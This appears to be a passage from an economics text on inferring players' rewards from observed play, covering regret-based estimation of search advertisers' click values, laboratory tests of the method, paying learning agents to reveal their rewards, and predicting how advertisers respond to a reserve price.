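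These predictions hold Southwest's policy fixed at a stated value. A subsidy that brought American into more markets might lead Southwest to withdraw from some of them, and to predict that, we would also need to know Southwest's rewards. Liu and Lin point out that even if we know a player's reward up to a constant, we can compute only that player's best response to a specified law and specified rival policies. We can't determine from it which equilibrium will follow.

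The constant matters for measuring welfare. Adding 1 to every reward changes no choice, but it raises the airline's total value by 20 at a discount factor of 0.95. A regulator could therefore predict how a known subsidy would change American's choices if Southwest's policy stayed the same, but not whether American was making money on the route. Liu and Lin cite Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and two papers by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017 and 2021) for this distinction between predicting choices and measuring welfare.

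## Advertisers who adjust their bids by trial and error

Liu and Lin's method assumes that American responds to the policy Southwest actually follows, but advertisers on a search engine rarely know what their rivals will do. Each search triggers a new auction, new campaigns start every day, and many advertisers use software that adjusts their bids by trial and error. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much a click is worth to such an advertiser without assuming that the advertisers have reached an equilibrium.

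### Regret against the best fixed bid

The auction ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad's position. If a click is worth v to the advertiser, the advertiser's average reward per auction is vP − C, where P is its average number of clicks and C is its average cost.

Until now, regret has meant what a player could gain by changing policy while the others kept theirs. Here everyone's bids keep changing, so regret is defined over time. It compares what the advertiser earned with what the best fixed bid would have earned against the bids its rivals actually made:

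Regret = max over b′ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(b′) − u_t(b_t)],

where b_t is the advertiser's bid in period t, u_t(b) is what a bid of b would have earned in that period, and the sum runs over all T periods.

Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that this regret is at most some small ε. Players who repeat a Nash equilibrium satisfy the condition with ε = 0, but so do many players whose strategies keep changing. An α-approximate equilibrium also limits a player's average loss, but it requires everyone's policy to stay fixed.

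Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes having no regret as a lower bound on rationality, because a player who always best-responds also satisfies it. Simple software can achieve small regret too. One such algorithm, exponential weights, favours bids that would have earned more in the past, much as a softmax player favours actions that earn more on average now. With k possible bids, n periods and rewards between 0 and h, its average regret is at most

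2h √(ln k / n).

An advertiser that chooses among 60 bids once an hour can be sure of regret below 0.05h only after about nine months. Its regret will be much lower if its rivals' bids are easier to respond to than in the worst case.

### The values that fit a bid history

Suppose an advertiser's record, and the results that two fixed bids would have produced, are as follows.

| | Clicks per auction | Cost per auction |
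|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Higher fixed bid | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Lower fixed bid | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The higher bid would have brought 0.1 more clicks and cost 0.30 more. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then 0.1v ≤ 0.30 + ε, so v is at most 3 + 10ε. The lower bid would have saved 0.25 and lost 0.1 clicks, so v is at least 2.5 − 10ε.

With zero regret, a click is therefore worth between 2.5 and 3. Allowing for more irrationality widens this range. With regret of up to 0.05, a click could be worth anything from 2 to 3.5, a range three times as wide.

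In general, each alternative bid b′ gives the condition

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

where ΔP and ΔC are the changes in average clicks and cost from switching to b′. The pairs (v, ε) that satisfy all these conditions form a convex set. Bids close to the actual ones can narrow the range of values a lot when regret is zero, but they stop being useful as soon as the observer allows some regret. For example, a bid that would have brought 0.51 clicks at a cost of 1.028 limits v to 2.8 if regret is zero, but only to 7.8 if it is 0.05.

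Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid had cost 0.65 instead of 0.75, zero regret would require v to be both at least 3.5 and at most 3. The smallest regret consistent with any value would then be 0.025, with v = 3.25 the only possibility.

Nekipelov and colleagues use this idea to choose a single value from the set. They divide the regret each value requires by what the best fixed bid would have earned, and choose the value with the smallest ratio. Using a ratio makes ads with different stakes comparable. Here the smallest ratio is 0.025/0.65, or about 4%. However, they search only over regrets of zero or more, so the method doesn't pick out a single value when a range of values is consistent with zero regret, as in the first example.

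The search engine can find ΔP and ΔC by rerunning recorded auctions with a different bid. If it reruns N auctions, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets shrinks at a rate of about (log N / N)^(1/3), provided that cost doesn't jump as clicks increase and each additional click costs more than the last. An earlier method by Athey and Nekipelov, which assumes equilibrium, converges at a rate of 1/N^(1/3). Dropping that assumption therefore requires little extra data but leaves a wider range of possible values.

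### What the bids revealed

The data came from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing over one week. All were in the same industry, and their bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour. Each account had many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids.

In a typical account, about 30% of the listings could be explained with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average, and tended to bid a slightly smaller share on listings with more regret.

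Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on the listings with substantial regret. That is plausible, but a change in an advertiser's value during the week could also produce substantial regret, because the method assumes a constant value. The near-zero regrets are the smallest that any value allows, so an advertiser's regret at its true value could be higher.

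Nobody knew the Bing advertisers' true values, so Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 120 people values between 21 and 45 coins per click and had them bid in groups of five, in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The participants never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the session went on.

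In auctions with the pricing rule described above, the regret method's typical error in the estimated value was 26%, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference between 26% and 31% was statistically significant. The regret method thus did at least as well with a weaker assumption, but its error was still large.

The errors were worst for participants with low values. Those with the lowest value earned over 50% less than their best fixed bid would have earned, compared with less than 6% for those with the highest value. A low-value bidder should usually accept a low position on the page, but these participants kept trying to win. Their bids would have made more sense if their values had been higher, so the value with the least regret was too high, by 37% on average for the lowest-value group under this pricing rule.

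Nisan and Noti's later paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), proposes averaging over all possible values, giving each a weight that falls exponentially with the regret it implies. This should help with the low-value bidders, because their regret rises more slowly below the estimated value than above it, so averaging lowers the estimate. A similar average reduced the errors in the laboratory data.

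### Paying players to reveal their rewards

All of this assumes a fixed record of play. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study an outsider who can pay the players for taking particular actions. They assume that the players have small regret, but not that they use any particular learning rule.

Return to Ada and Ben's stag hunt, and divide the rewards by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1. When Ben hunts stag, Ada gains 0.25 by hunting stag instead of hare. An observer who sees her always hunt stag learns only that the gain isn't negative. A payer can measure it as follows:

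1. Offer Ada 1 for either action.
2. After each round, lower the payment for the action she just took and raise the other payment by the same amount.
3. After many rounds, average the payments.

While Ada keeps hunting stag, the payment for stag falls. Once hare pays 0.25 more than stag, she has no reason to prefer either. If the gap grows larger, she will eventually switch to hare, which narrows it again. The average payments approach 0.875 for stag and 1.125 for hare, and the difference of 0.25 is her gain.

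This works because the payer and Ada are in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which she tries to maximise her reward plus payment and the payer tries to minimise it. If both have small regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, and the payer's equilibrium strategy makes both actions worth the same to Ada. Simply searching for the payment at which she switches actions could fail, because a learner's choices depend on past payments as well as the current one.

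The payer can also find out how Ada's rewards for hare and stag compare when Ben hunts hare, which nobody could learn from watching them hunt stag together. It signals to Ben to hunt hare and pays him 2 for doing so, which outweighs any difference in his own rewards. It then repeats the procedure with Ada and finds that hare is worth 0.5 more to her than stag. This rules out both of the misleading tables from the stag hunt section. As before, the payer can't tell from her choices whether she would rather they both hunted stag or both hunted hare.

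If a player's total regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the number of rounds needed to recover its rewards with an error of ε grows as 1/ε² times a power of the number of joint actions. Ignoring constant factors, the proof's bound for ε = 0.1 and C = 1 is about 500,000 rounds for the stag hunt and 360 billion for two players with ten actions each. Better algorithms may need far fewer rounds, but no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε² growth. A player whose average regret may be as large as ε can act as if its rewards differed from the true ones by ε, so the payer has to wait until the average regret is small enough.

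Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the total payment must grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, because the payer may have to compensate a player every round for doing something the player dislikes.

Small regret doesn't rule out deception either. The food van that pretended to have a better alternative lost 0.3 a day while the town experimented. If its total regret over 10,000 days is allowed to reach 100, it can keep up the pretence for 333 days, so an experiment shorter than that could mislead the town.

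Once the payer has learned the rewards, it can use them to steer the players towards an outcome it prefers. It pays slightly more than its estimates imply is necessary, to allow for error. Its average result approaches the best it could have achieved had it known the game from the start, and the shortfall halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. A leader who cannot make payments and can only change its own policy may be unable to learn a no-regret player's rewards at all. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that learning them is impossible without knowing the details of the player's learning algorithm or assuming some further regularity.

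Payments can also come from other players. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) models players whose software agents pay one another for taking particular actions. An observer unaware of these payments would mistake their effects for part of the players' own rewards.

### Predicting the response to a new reserve price

Suppose the search engine wants to introduce a reserve price, a minimum price per click, of 2.70. The advertiser in the first example would lose money on every click if its value were 2.5 but not if it were 3, so even with zero regret the search engine can't tell whether the advertiser would stay. At a reserve of 2.20, the advertiser would stay if its regret was zero, but if its regret could be 0.05, its value might be only 2 and it might leave. At a reserve of 4, it should leave whether its regret is zero or could be 0.05.

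These predictions concern only what is worthwhile in the long run. How soon the advertiser responds, and what it bids in the meantime, depends on its learning rule. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, estimated the values of thousands of Bing advertisers by the quantal regret method and combined them with several possible rules. One was gradient ascent,

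next bid = current bid + s × (slope of reward at current bid),

where s is a step size fitted to each advertiser's past bids. If the slope is 0.1, an advertiser with s = 1 raises its bid by 0.1 and one with s = 5 raises it by 0.5, even if a click is worth the same to both.

The table shows the average percentage error in the predicted bids. In the changed-market test, the methods learned from bids made at night and predicted bids on days when bids were significantly higher. The two tests covered different lengths of time, so the errors are comparable only within a column.

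| Prediction method | Similar market | Changed market |
|---|---|---|
| Value with gradient ascent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Value with best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest trained on past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |

A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, did better when the market stayed the same, but estimating the value helped when the market changed. The two methods that used the value differed only in the learning rule, yet one had more than twice the other's error in the similar market.

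The value per click also seems to leave out part of what advertisers want. Adding a preference about ad visibility cut the gradient method's error in the similar market from 12.0% to 10.8%.

This is encouraging evidence that a search engine can predict how advertisers adapt to conditions it can already measure. At each hour of the test, the methods that used the value had data from earlier hours on how clicks and costs depended on the bid. Before introducing a reserve price, the search engine would also have to predict this relationship, which depends on how every other advertiser responds.

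If an advertiser replaces its bidding software, the fitted step size may no longer apply. The estimated range of values remains valid as long as a click is still worth the same. Conclusions that require only small regret also remain valid. Nekipelov and colleagues cite one such result by Caragiannis and colleagues, that bidders with no regret in this auction achieve at least 30% of the highest possible total value. Value estimates are less reliable if they depend on assuming a particular algorithm, as *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) does. That approach works with any auction format, but if the assumed algorithm is wrong, the estimates may be wrong too.

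The learning rule also affects how far a search engine could exploit an advertiser. Hindsight regret compares a bidder's record with a single fixed bid. Swap regret is more demanding because it compares the record with the results of replacing every use of one bid with another, such as bidding 3 each time the bidder bid 2. Hartline reports that a leader can manipulate some algorithms with small hindsight regret to earn more than it could from the best fixed commitment, but gains nothing extra against algorithms with small swap regret. Two advertisers with the same value per click could therefore respond very differently to a search engine that kept changing its reserve price to exploit how they learn.
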